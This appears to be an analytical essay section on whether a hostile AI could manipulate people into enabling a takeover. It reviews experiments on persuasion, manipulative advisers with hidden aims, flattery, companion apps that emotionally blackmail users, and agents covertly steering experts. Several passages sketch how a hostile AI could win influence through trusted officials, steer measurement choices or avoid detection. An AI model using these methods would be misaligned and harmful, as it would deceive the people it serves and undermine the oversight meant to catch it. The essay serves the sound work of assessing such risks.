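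The accounts also used false identities. One posed as a victim of rape, another as a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and another as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum's members had not consented to the experiment, and the researchers decided not to publish after a public outcry. Linch thinks the experiment is more realistic because it was unethical, since an AI trying to take over would also lie.

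The point about lying is fair, but the result deserves less weight than a published one because outsiders cannot fully check the methods. Also, if most users hardly ever change anyone's mind, an account can outperform 98 per cent of them and still fail most of the time. More importantly, people go to r/ChangeMyView to read arguments against their own views. Like the participants in paid studies, they had already agreed to listen, so the experiment did not test whether AI could win the attention of people who hadn't.

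Linch's best guess in October 2026 was that AI was somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in the broad sense, well below its performance against debaters and fundraisers. Linch gives the general impression of real-world effects more weight than the experiments, but with moderate uncertainty, partly because people may not yet be getting the best out of the latest models. What present AI achieves in the world also depends on who uses it and for what, so an estimate of it is a poor guide to what the same models could do if they pursued a plan of their own.

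### Would a superintelligence have trouble getting attention?

A superintelligence could write a better first message than any campaign, but people would still have limited time to pay attention to it. This would limit mass persuasion even if the AI were nearly irresistible once a conversation had begun.

A superintelligence would have much less trouble manipulating a small number of people. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that an AI could work through someone's close allies, constituents and social media feeds, as well as approaching the person directly, until it influenced nearly all the information that person saw. Doing this to a whole country would take enormous resources, but for one minister it might mean reaching thirty people, most of whom read their messages carefully as part of their job. The minister could still meet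 someone the AI had not reached, and the more people it approached, the more likely two of them would be to compare what they had been told.

The AI could also wait for people to raise the subject themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with its assistant Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and only about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a week would receive about 10,000 such requests. Those users would all be attentive, but Velez and colleagues point out that people who bring up politics are probably the most engaged and the hardest to persuade. Companion chatbots have even more of their users' attention, because people use them for the conversation itself.

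A hostile AI that people already trusted would have the least need to compete for their attention when they asked for its help with the very decision it wanted to influence. In the eight-week experiment, the researchers told the assistant to argue about basic income only in conversations on related subjects, such as financial stability or welfare policy, and people did not often start one. An official who asks an AI which of three contractors should run a power station, however, has already chosen the subject and intends to act on the answer. Studies of political persuasion have largely not tested this situation. An AI that people did not yet consult in this way would be in much the same position as the campaigns, sending messages to people who mostly do not reply.

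## Does the human mind have weaknesses that cannot be patched?

An AI that has somebody's attention still needs a weakness it can exploit before people repair it. Three kinds of weakness give an attacker very different amounts of control. Faults of perception make people see or hear things wrongly. Biases in choice lead people to choose badly in predictable ways, even when they see their options correctly. Social and emotional needs, such as the wish for company or approval, are not faults, but anyone who can satisfy or threaten them gains some influence. Controlling a person means getting them to do a particular thing they would otherwise refuse to do, which is much harder than getting them to make a mistake.

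### Images that fool people

Small changes to a photograph can make an image-recognition program mislabel a panda as a gibbon, although people see no difference. Researchers find these changes by calculating how each pixel affects the program's answer, which they cannot do with a living brain. But changes that fool one program often fool others, so Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether such changes could also fool people (*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, 2018). They altered photographs to fool ten programs at once, then showed them to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each. People had to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes with these photographs than with photographs that had the same alteration flipped upside down, so reduced image quality alone does not explain the extra mistakes.

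The effect was small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, in which errors increased by 4 to 9 percentage points. The effect is also hard to detect when people have time to look properly. Elsayed and colleagues' typical altered photograph did not fool people who had unlimited time. To detect the effect under those conditions, Veerabadran and colleagues showed about 1,170 people two versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. People picked the version that programs rated more cat-like 53 to 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the alterations had no effect, even though many of the photographs did not show a cat.

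How often people agree with a program's label for an image also depends on the other labels researchers let them choose from. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* describes an image of a fluorescent orange curve that a program confidently labelled a volcano. For images like this, people's agreement with the program fell to near chance when the other choices also suited the image, as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" suit the orange curve.

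*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports much larger effects. The researchers designed their alterations using programs trained to resist small changes to images, which may therefore process images more like people do. People looked at each picture for a fifth of a second and said which of nine kinds of animal it showed. With the largest alterations that still counted as small, about 90 per cent of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers tried to make people see a particular animal, people named it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance. Showing the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

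It is debatable whether these people made a mistake. If most viewers see a dog in a picture, it is to some extent a picture of a dog, and painters have always been able to make those. The surprising part is how little the program had to change the picture.

Flashing lights have a more drastic effect, because they can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. But few people have this condition, and a seizure stops someone acting rather than making them do what the attacker wants. Altered images change what a person sees, but what the person does about it still depends on their aims and on what else they know. For example, a guard who mistakes a dog for a cat still has no reason to open the gate. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that a photograph of a politician might be altered to make him look less trustworthy. That could matter in a very close election, but an effect of a few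 points on people who are more or less guessing would probably be smaller among voters who have known about the politician for years.

### Steering people's choices in three games

Experiments on choice come closer to showing that an AI can control behaviour. Dan and Loewenstein (2019) launched a competition in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* to test whether mathematical models of choice could be used to influence people more efficiently than psychologists' general principles. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) borrowed the competition's task and built an AI that learned to steer people without psychological theory.

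Researchers first recorded how hundreds of people played a game under ordinary conditions, and trained a neural network to predict each player's next move. They then trained a second AI, the adversary, on this artificial player for hundreds of thousands of steps, rewarding it whenever the artificial player behaved as they wanted. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people.

In the first game, people chose between two squares 100 times and saw a smiling face whenever they won a cent. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would pay. It had to give each square exactly 25 winning turns while steering people towards one particular square. The 157 people who played against it chose that square 70 per cent of the time, although the equal number of winning turns might suggest 50. The adversary rewarded the target square until people had settled on it, then used up the other square's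 winning turns when it predicted that nobody would choose it.

A player who has often won on the left and hardly ever on the right is reasonable to go left. The adversary succeeded by controlling which evidence the player saw, and most people would have drawn the same conclusion from it. An AI that prepared a manager's reports could similarly lead the manager to favor one of two suppliers by drawing attention to that supplier's good weeks and the other's bad ones.

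The second game tested attention. People had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which came up on a tenth of the 350 turns. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare shapes, and it put more of them towards the end, when people were more likely to slip. People made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. That is almost a quarter more, but it amounts to about two extra mistakes in 350 turns.

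In the third game, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest any amount of it with the adversary. The researchers tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to give back. When trained to earn as much as possible, the adversary repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once people trusted it, and repaid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Confidence tricksters have long used this method, but the adversary learned it from data on how people invest. The researchers also trained a version to share the money fairly, and it narrowed the gap between the two players' earnings.

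Steering choices in these games is far from controlling a person's life. The players earned 40 cents plus whatever they won, so they had little reason to think hard. They had only a few possible moves, the adversary controlled all the feedback, and they could not ask anyone else how the game worked. The adversary also needed a good model of the player. An adversary that had learned to steer a standard learning algorithm got the artificial human player to choose the target option only 58 per cent of the time, and an adversary that had learned to steer humans got the algorithm to do so only 55 per cent of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that the model's predictions may become unreliable when an adversary pushes people into situations that don't arise in ordinary play.

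Researchers have since built models that predict people's choices in many tasks. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes the first of them, Centaur, a large language model with extra training on data from psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised models, and it worked on unfamiliar tasks. Later models draw on surveys and social media as well as experiments, and some aim to predict individual people.

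But predicting someone's next choice from their previous ones is easier than simulating how they would play a whole game. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur predicted choices well but behaved quite differently from people when it had to play by itself. In one task, people explore more when they know they have several choices left, and Centaur failed to reproduce this. In a card-sorting test, it kept following old rules much more often than people do. A superintelligence would presumably have a better model, but that model would have to be accurate in the unusual situations in which the AI planned to put people, where it would have the least data.

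### Advisers with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested decisions closer to those of everyday life. They asked 233 people to imagine themselves in three situations and talk each one over with GPT-4o. Some people chose between purchases, such as fitness trackers or weight-loss medicines. Others chose how to respond to an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might carry subscription fees that exceeded the buyer's budget, and a harmful response to the quarrel might encourage self-blame.

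People rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with one of three versions of the AI. The neutral version tried to help. The manipulative version secretly tried to steer people toward a particular harmful option. A third version had the same hidden aim and a list of manipulative tactics from the psychological literature. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option or to the good one.

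| Version of the AI | Purchases: switched to harmful | Purchases: switched to good | Emotional: switched to harmful | Emotional: switched to good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

For purchases, the abstract gives 35.8 per cent rather than 28.3 for harmful switches with the neutral version, so the hidden aim added between 24 and 34 percentage points. For emotional problems, it added about 29. The list of tactics made almost no difference to these totals, so an AI may not need special knowledge of manipulation to have this effect.

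Between 76 and 87 per cent of people found the manipulative versions helpful, compared with 87 to 98 per cent for the neutral one. Nobody asked them whether the AI had a hidden motive, but some mentioned signs of one. With purchases, 13 per cent did so after talking to the manipulative version, and 29 per cent after talking to the version that also had the tactics, so the tactics may have made the motive easier to notice. With emotional problems, fewer than 10 per cent mentioned any signs with either version.

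The emotional problems also give some evidence about social and emotional needs. The version with tactics most often tried to make people feel good, doing so in 46 per cent of its replies about emotional problems and 30 per cent of those about purchases. It used guilt in only about 5 per cent of its replies about emotional problems. But across all three versions of the AI, people switched to a harmful option in 32 per cent of cases involving emotional problems, compared with 49 per cent for purchases. They may trust their own judgement more about friends than about fitness trackers.

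Sabour and colleagues' results support the view that people are exploitable, but mainly when they have little information of their own. The products were imaginary and had no brand names, so participants could not look up reviews. They did not lose money or quarrel with a real friend, and they reported only their preferences, which may differ from what they would do. However, the study excluded people with mental health conditions, which an attacker would be unlikely to do. An AI could also exploit a lonely person's need for company more over months of daily conversation than in ten turns about a hypothetical friend.

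### What training can repair

These weaknesses would matter less if people could learn to resist manipulation. Employers have tried hard to teach staff to resist phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into clicking on a link or revealing a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health for eight months. About once a month, each employee received a simulated phishing email. Those who clicked on the link saw a page of training, except for a control group, who saw only an error message. The training lowered the rate of clicking by only about 2 percentage points. There was also no detectable link between how recently employees had taken the compulsory annual course on computer security and how likely they were to click.

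The content of the email mattered far more than the training. The least tempting emails fooled 1 or 2 per cent of employees, and the most tempting fooled about 30 per cent. An attacker can therefore easily outweigh the benefit of the training by writing more tempting emails.

The results were poor partly because employees hardly looked at the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed fewer than a quarter of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

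More than 56 per cent of the employees clicked at least once, so the problem was not confined to a small, gullible group. This is about what we would expect if everybody had a 10 per cent chance of clicking each month, since 57 per cent would then click at least once in eight months (1 − 0.9⁸). An attacker may need only one person to click. If each member of a team of 20 has a 10 per cent chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is 88 per cent. Training that reduced each person's chance to 8 per cent would lower this only to 81 per cent.

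Warnings about misinformation work better at first, but people forget them. In what psychologists call inoculation, people learn how a misleading argument works and see a weakened example before they meet the real thing. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, tested this in five experiments with 11,759 people. A text that prepared people for a misleading petition about climate science had an effect of 0.74 standard deviations immediately after they read it, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. The effect of an online game in which people practised spreading fake news fell from 0.78 to 0.24 within nine days, when it was no longer statistically significant. Inoculation by video could still work after a month.

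How long the protection lasted depended mainly on how much people remembered, so reminders should help. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* cites an earlier experiment in which the benefit of a game had worn off after two months, but lasted for three when the researchers kept testing people. Someone who faces manipulation every week may therefore stay alert to it, but a laboratory manager who faces one serious attempt in her career, at a time the attacker chooses, has probably forgotten most of her training course.

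Training against biases in judgement has had more lasting success. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) is a study of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Business students played a detective game for 80 to 100 minutes, with practice problems and personal feedback on their mistakes. In an apparently unrelated class, they had to decide whether a racing team should compete on a cold day, a problem based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Racing looked attractive unless the students compared two charts, which together showed that the engine would almost certainly fail.

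Among the 290 students in the analysis, 72.2 per cent of those without training chose to race, compared with 58.8 per cent of those with it. Training made the wrong choice about 19 per cent less common (the abstract first gave this as 29 per cent). Students who had trained six or seven weeks earlier did slightly worse than those who had trained within the previous 11 days, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) had already found that a single session could reduce several biases by roughly a fifth or more, even on types of problem the training had not covered.

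This is better than most psychologists would have expected. In *Rewiring decision-making* (2024), Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti write that most evidence since 1972 had supported the view that people cannot learn to make better decisions. But even after an hour and a half of good training, most of the students made the wrong choice, although they had charts in front of them that gave the right answer and nobody was trying to keep them from it.

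### Repairing the procedure instead of the mind

Minds are harder to update than software partly because each person has to learn a correction, remember it, and recognise when to use it. Many of our weaknesses are also side effects of abilities we need. Suppose a clerk handles 1,000 requests a year, two of them fraudulent. If training makes her refuse one more fraud a year but also 5 per cent of the genuine requests, she will annoy about 50 honest people, and her employer will soon tell her to be less suspicious.

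Some faults persist even when people understand them. Someone who knows how an optical illusion works still sees two equal lines as unequal, but they can measure the lines with a ruler. Many rules and devices protect people similarly. Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations would get more from technical measures than from training. One such measure is a password manager that fills in a password only on the correct website, however convincing the phishing email. Arup would have been harder to defraud if every large transfer had required a call back to a number already on file, even if the employee had believed that every face on the screen was real. Training also cannot stop flashing images from triggering seizures in some people with epilepsy, so British broadcasters have to limit those images.

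Rules also let people benefit from their differences. An attacker who needs to fool any one member of a team can look for the weakest, so the attacker gains if some are much easier to fool than others. But if a payment needs approval from two particular people, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of falling for the trick, the chance that both do is only 1 per cent. That chance would be higher for two accountants with the same training and assumptions, because a story that fools one will often fool the other. A second signature therefore adds more protection if the second person thinks differently from the first.

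Differences between people also make it hard to manipulate a whole population at once. The most widely shared weaknesses, such as susceptibility to optical illusions, give an attacker very little control. Those that might give real control, such as a man's debts or his resentment of his brother, vary from person to person, so the attacker has to discover them separately. This is much less of an obstacle for an AI that has time to study a few important people.

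A rule can fail too, because the people applying it may make an exception for someone who sounds plausible and is in a hurry, and senior people can often override it. It also usually covers only the kinds of attack that someone has foreseen. A hostile AI advising the organisation could argue, perhaps truthfully, that the rule wasted a lot of time. Still, a bank can change its payment procedure in a week, whereas its staff may never learn to spot every fraud. The claim that people could not repair their weaknesses in time is therefore well supported for individual minds but weaker for institutions, at least once they know what to guard against.

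### Is there any evidence for a cognitive exploit?

Most evidence that people can be exploited concerns weaknesses swindlers already knew about, such as trust in a helpful adviser or in a partner who has paid so far. A hostile AI could do a lot with these. The strong version of the argument, however, depends on cognitive exploits, which would make a mind malfunction in a way the attacker chose.

An experiment on monkeys is probably the closest anyone has come to finding a weakness that cannot be patched. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded activity at about ten sites in a part of a monkey's brain that helps to recognise objects. Overnight, they used a computer model of the visual system to design small changes to a new set of photographs, and the next day they showed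 the altered photographs to the same monkey. The changes were nearly invisible to people, but they strongly raised activity at the chosen site and had little effect on the others. At one site, the original photographs produced between 54 and 294 spikes (nerve impulses) a second, and the altered ones averaged 514. In another test, the researchers produced a pattern of activity that spelled "MIT" when plotted.

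This does resemble an exploit, because the researchers chose a brain state in advance and produced it with pictures that looked ordinary. The effects of altered images on people have also grown quickly, from a few extra errors in 2018 to about 90 per cent wrong answers in a different task in 2023. The increase came after researchers began using programs that process images more like human vision does. It would therefore be rash to treat the effects found so far as a limit.

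But the researchers measured the monkeys' neurons, not their behaviour. They also needed recordings from each animal and a different alteration for each photograph, since their model predicted that no single alteration would work on every photograph. An AI that generated everything on someone's screen could perhaps supply the alterations, but it would normally have no recordings from that person's brain. It might not need them, since in 2023 Gaziv and colleagues used programs trained on labelled photographs, rather than brain recordings, to change what people saw.

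A larger obstacle is that nobody has a model of how a brain weighs loyalty to an employer against the fear of prison that is comparable to the unusually good model the researchers had of the part of the brain they were trying to influence. Without one, an AI would have to search for exploits by trial and error on people, who might notice. A superintelligence might eventually build such a model, but the experiments on vision do not show that it would find an input that overrides a person's judgement, and there may be no such input.

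Nobody has found a picture or a sentence that reliably makes people hand over money against their judgement. Advertisers and fraudsters would have profited from one, so their failure to find it is some evidence that no easy exploit exists. It is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could find, because they lacked the detailed model of the brain that it might have.

Even a real exploit would not remove every obstacle. If a payment needed approval from two people and the exploit worked on only one of them, the other could still refuse. To get past both, the AI would need an exploit that worked on different brains, or enough information about each person to design a separate one.

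## Can attachment and reliance give an AI influence without argument?

An AI may not need an exploit, or even a good argument, to influence someone who already likes it, needs it or defers to it. People do favours for friends without asking why, and a busy manager signs what a trusted assistant has drafted. Someone attached to an AI gives it time, confides in it and does not want to lose it. Someone who only relies on an AI may feel nothing for it, but lets it settle questions they would otherwise have to think about. In both cases the user starts the conversation, so the AI does not have to compete for attention, which most campaigns fail to get.

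In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) treats "relationship-seeking" as a capability separate from deception and persuasion. Relationship-seeking means producing output that encourages users to treat the AI as a social partner. An AI could then use the rapport, or what the user had told it, to persuade them more effectively.

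### Four weeks with a friendly AI

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested how this behaviour affects people over a month. The researchers made five versions of the open model Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences they had never had and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers controlled the warmth with a steering vector, a pattern of activity inside the model that goes with friendly behaviour. Adding more of the pattern makes the model warmer, and subtracting more makes it colder.

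In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version of the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also decided at random whether people discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the AI could draw on earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and came back a month later.

At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings fell for the warm versions and rose for the cold ones. People never rated the warm versions as more helpful.

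But people who used a warm version became more attached. They felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this sadness grew over the month, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. They also became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, by about 6 points, whereas a single conversation had no detectable effect on this a month later. Addiction researchers distinguish "liking" an experience from "wanting" to repeat it, and Kirk and colleagues regard a gap between the two as a possible early sign of dependence.

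Moderate warmth, at about half the maximum dose, had the strongest effects. The warmest version put people off, perhaps because its displays of emotion seemed wrong in a machine. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models were becoming more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model scored about 0.3 on a scale where 0.5 had the strongest effect.

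At the end of the month, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44 per cent did. They reported much more sadness at parting than those who didn't (65.6 against 35.9). The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single conversation, although the researchers had not assigned people to the two trials at random. The farewells are weaker evidence about warmth than they appear. Some were probably just polite, and so many people said goodbye to the coldest version that the warm versions had no significant advantage overall.

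Kirk and colleagues also report that 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. That figure is hard to interpret, because the ratings are noisy, and sorting people by whether each rating rose or fell could put roughly a quarter of them in this group by chance. Comparing versions of the AI is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters. After four weeks, warmth had made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health.

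People following its suggestions would be more useful to a hostile AI than people missing it. The trial's closest measure of this was reliance, which covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acting on its advice and using its information. Warmth raised reliance by only 2.7 points. Talking about personal matters raised it by 8.6, and that effect grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. The trial shows that attachment can form within a month, but not how much an AI could do with it, because the AI never asked anyone to do something they would normally refuse.

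People were also fairly comfortable sharing personal information with every version, rating their comfort at 68 out of 100 on average. In separate experiments that Gausen describes, 16,000 people played deception games that gave them an incentive to keep information from an AI, and AI was better than humans at getting secrets out of them. An AI might therefore be able to learn about an official's debts or grievances without being especially charming.

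### Flattery

AI can also win trust by agreeing with people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 leading models approved of what users said they had done. The models approved 49 per cent more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. This is a relative difference, so if humans approved in 40 per cent of cases, the models would approve in about 60 per cent.

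In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people, a single exchange with a flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a quarrel and repair it. This may be because the flattering answers less often mentioned the other person and how things might look to them. The Decoder reports that the effect was no smaller when the AI wrote in a neutral tone or when the researchers told people the answer came from an AI. According to the study's 2025 preprint, people also trusted the flattering AI more, thought its answers were better and were more likely to want to use it again.

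Flattery gives an AI limited control, because it mostly strengthens views people already hold. It would not turn a contented officer against his government. However, an AI with many users could look for an officer who already believed his superiors had treated him unfairly, and agree with him. If he also stopped making up with friends and colleagues after quarrels, he would have fewer people to tell him he was wrong. This scenario goes well beyond the experiments, which measured what people intended to do after a brief exchange.

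### When a company changes the companion

Outside experiments, attachment is easiest to see when a company changes the AI. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analysed 54,861 posts on Reddit forums about ChatGPT and the companion app Replika. They compared posts from the 30 days before and after each of two updates. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about children. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many users valued for its warmth, with the reportedly colder GPT-5.

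The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent on the Replika forum and from 20 to 33 per cent on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, about 20 per cent on the Replika forum and 15 per cent on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". After the protests, OpenAI restored paying customers' access to GPT-4o within days.

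These users changed a company's decision about which model to run, even though GPT-4o had no plan to stay in service. But they are not typical. De Freitas points out that people who post on Reddit are more likely to be heavy users, and suspects that both their circumstances, such as having few friends offline, and the design of the apps contribute to such reactions. Some of the anger may also have been ordinary annoyance that a favourite product had got worse.

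In the year before Kirk and colleagues' main trial, 33 per cent of the participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, but only 4 per cent did so daily. Most had used general assistants such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps.

Some companion apps try to keep their users from leaving. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) used diaries and interviews to follow 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed them into talking for longer, claimed to need their care and pushed for more intimacy, sometimes by starting sexual exchanges that the users did not want. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. The study cannot show how common this is, because it included only 16 people, all of whom were already in such relationships. Hiniker attributes the behaviour to the companies' interest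 in keeping customers, so emotional blackmail can appear in a product without any plan to harm its users.

### Cases described as "AI psychosis"

"AI psychosis" is a popular label, not a diagnosis, for cases in which a person's delusions begin or worsen during long conversations with a chatbot. For example, a user may come to believe he has made a world-changing discovery while the chatbot keeps agreeing with him. These cases matter here because delusions can lead people to do drastic things against their own interests, whereas most persuasion experiments measure only a rating or a small donation.

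OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 560,000 people. The estimate does not measure how many of them ChatGPT had made ill.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for the potential for "disempowerment", which roughly means that the AI could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found a severe potential for it in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of these, Claude emphatically endorsed users' beliefs that they were being persecuted or were very important. In others, it wrote entire personal messages that users apparently sent word for word. The potential for disempowerment became more common over time,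 and users rated conversations with this potential higher than others. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is a share of conversations rather than people, and it includes conversations in which no harm was confirmed.

Case reports that include transcripts can show that a chatbot encouraged a delusion, but not that the person would have stayed well without it. Someone who is becoming ill may sleep badly, withdraw from friends and spend the night talking to a chatbot, so heavy use could be a result of the illness. Some cases would also be coincidental. If 25 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis each year, a service with 800 million users would have about 200,000 new cases among them annually, even if it caused none of them.

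Trials of ordinary size cannot settle the matter either. At that rate, Kirk and colleagues would have expected about 0.04 new cases among their 2,028 participants in a month, so they would probably have missed even a tenfold increase. Chatbots agree with users so readily that they quite plausibly make some vulnerable people worse, but nobody knows how often this happens. Delusions would also be of limited use to a hostile AI, because a deluded person is hard to direct and usually alarms the people around him.

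### Experts and the AI they work with

An AI that wants to influence important decisions would probably find people's reliance more useful than their attachment, because competent people rely on tools they have no feelings about. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial of such reliance with 50 professional analysts (full paper: Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*). The analysts had to use Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, to evaluate an advice service for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend either extending the service to all farms or closing it.

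*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes four choices each analyst had to make along the way, each with two reasonable options: whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs, which statistical method to use, which farms to include, and whether larger farms should count for more. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

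The analysts went with the agent's option on the four choices 86 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent expected by chance. If the choices were independent, an agent with that success rate would get its way on all four about 55 per cent of the time, against 6 per cent by chance. Its influence on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips for the earlier choices were enough to predict 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. An AI that wanted a particular conclusion could therefore leave the recommendation to the expert and focus on influencing how things are measured, much as the adviser in the chemical plant example chose the safety test.

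The agent gave reasons, so this was not influence without argument, but the analysts mostly heard one side. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77 per cent of decisions. In 39 per cent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When the agent disagreed with a position an analyst had already taken, the analyst changed it in 60 per cent of cases.

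Few of them seemed aware of how much the agent had contributed. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of its arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Just over half thought the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. Experts had this difficulty before AI agents existed. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers had estate agents and students value houses after changing the asking prices. The asking price influenced both groups equally, but the estate agents largely denied it, while the students admitted it.

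The Anthropic trial supports only limited conclusions. It used one task with invented data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming. Almost a third had no more than two years' experience of analysis, and the researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Deferring to the agent was also fairly sensible. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI.

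Most importantly, both options were defensible, so an analyst lost little by agreeing. The trial does not show that experts would follow an AI into an obvious mistake, and in the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, people followed Claude much less often when it argued for wrong answers. But many important decisions have no obviously right answer, and if an AI pursued its aims only through such decisions, a reviewer would find no error.

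KIberblick reports that in a separate check, even an agent with no instructions to favour anything made the same five choices in 91 per cent of runs. Ten teams using the same model might therefore reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Herdağdelen and colleagues note that this could affect AI safety research, which a hostile AI would have particular reason to influence.

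### Influence without a hidden aim

People who expect a superintelligence to win by manipulation can point out that AI already influences people through attachment and reliance. A hostile AI could exploit the trust that earlier, harmless models had earned. Sceptics can reply that the most striking effects occur in a small and often vulnerable minority, and that no AI was using these effects to pursue a plan.

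The sceptics are probably right that strong attachment is rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users showed heightened emotional attachment to it. If officials were like other users, a thousand people in positions that a hostile AI cared about would include one or two such users. The AI could find far more among the general public, though whether devoted followers without office or expertise could help it gain power is a separate question.

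Flattery and reliance are harder to dismiss in this way. According to the flattery study's preprint, anyone can be susceptible, and in the Anthropic trial neither research experience nor education nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence.

Nobody planned these effects, so an AI that did plan them might achieve much more. Sabour and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, since advisers with a hidden aim led many people to choose worse products. But aiming for an effect does not always increase it. Kirk and colleagues found that too much warmth reduced attachment, and in Velez and colleagues' study, eight weeks of covert argument from an everyday assistant hardly changed people's political views. A hostile AI would also risk losing users' trust as soon as it used that trust for something they could recognise as harmful.

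An AI runs a greater risk of refusal or discovery when it exploits attachment than when it exploits reliance. To exploit a lonely man's affection, it has to ask him for something unusual, such as sending money or hiding a file, and he may refuse or tell his sister. An analyst who relies on the AI only has to accept its suggestion about how to measure crop yields, as she has done before.

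## Would people notice and stop it in time?

A takeover would probably need many acts of manipulation, so an AI could run very little risk with each one and still get caught eventually. People may need to see through only one of its lies, provided that discovering it lets them stop the rest.

### A race between success and exposure

Suppose that each attempt has a probability s of succeeding, that people discover what the AI is doing with probability d during each attempt, and that the AI keeps trying until one of these things happens. An attempt that neither succeeds nor gives the AI away has probability (1 − s)(1 − d) and simply leads to another attempt. The chance that the AI succeeds before people discover it is therefore

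s / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − d)).

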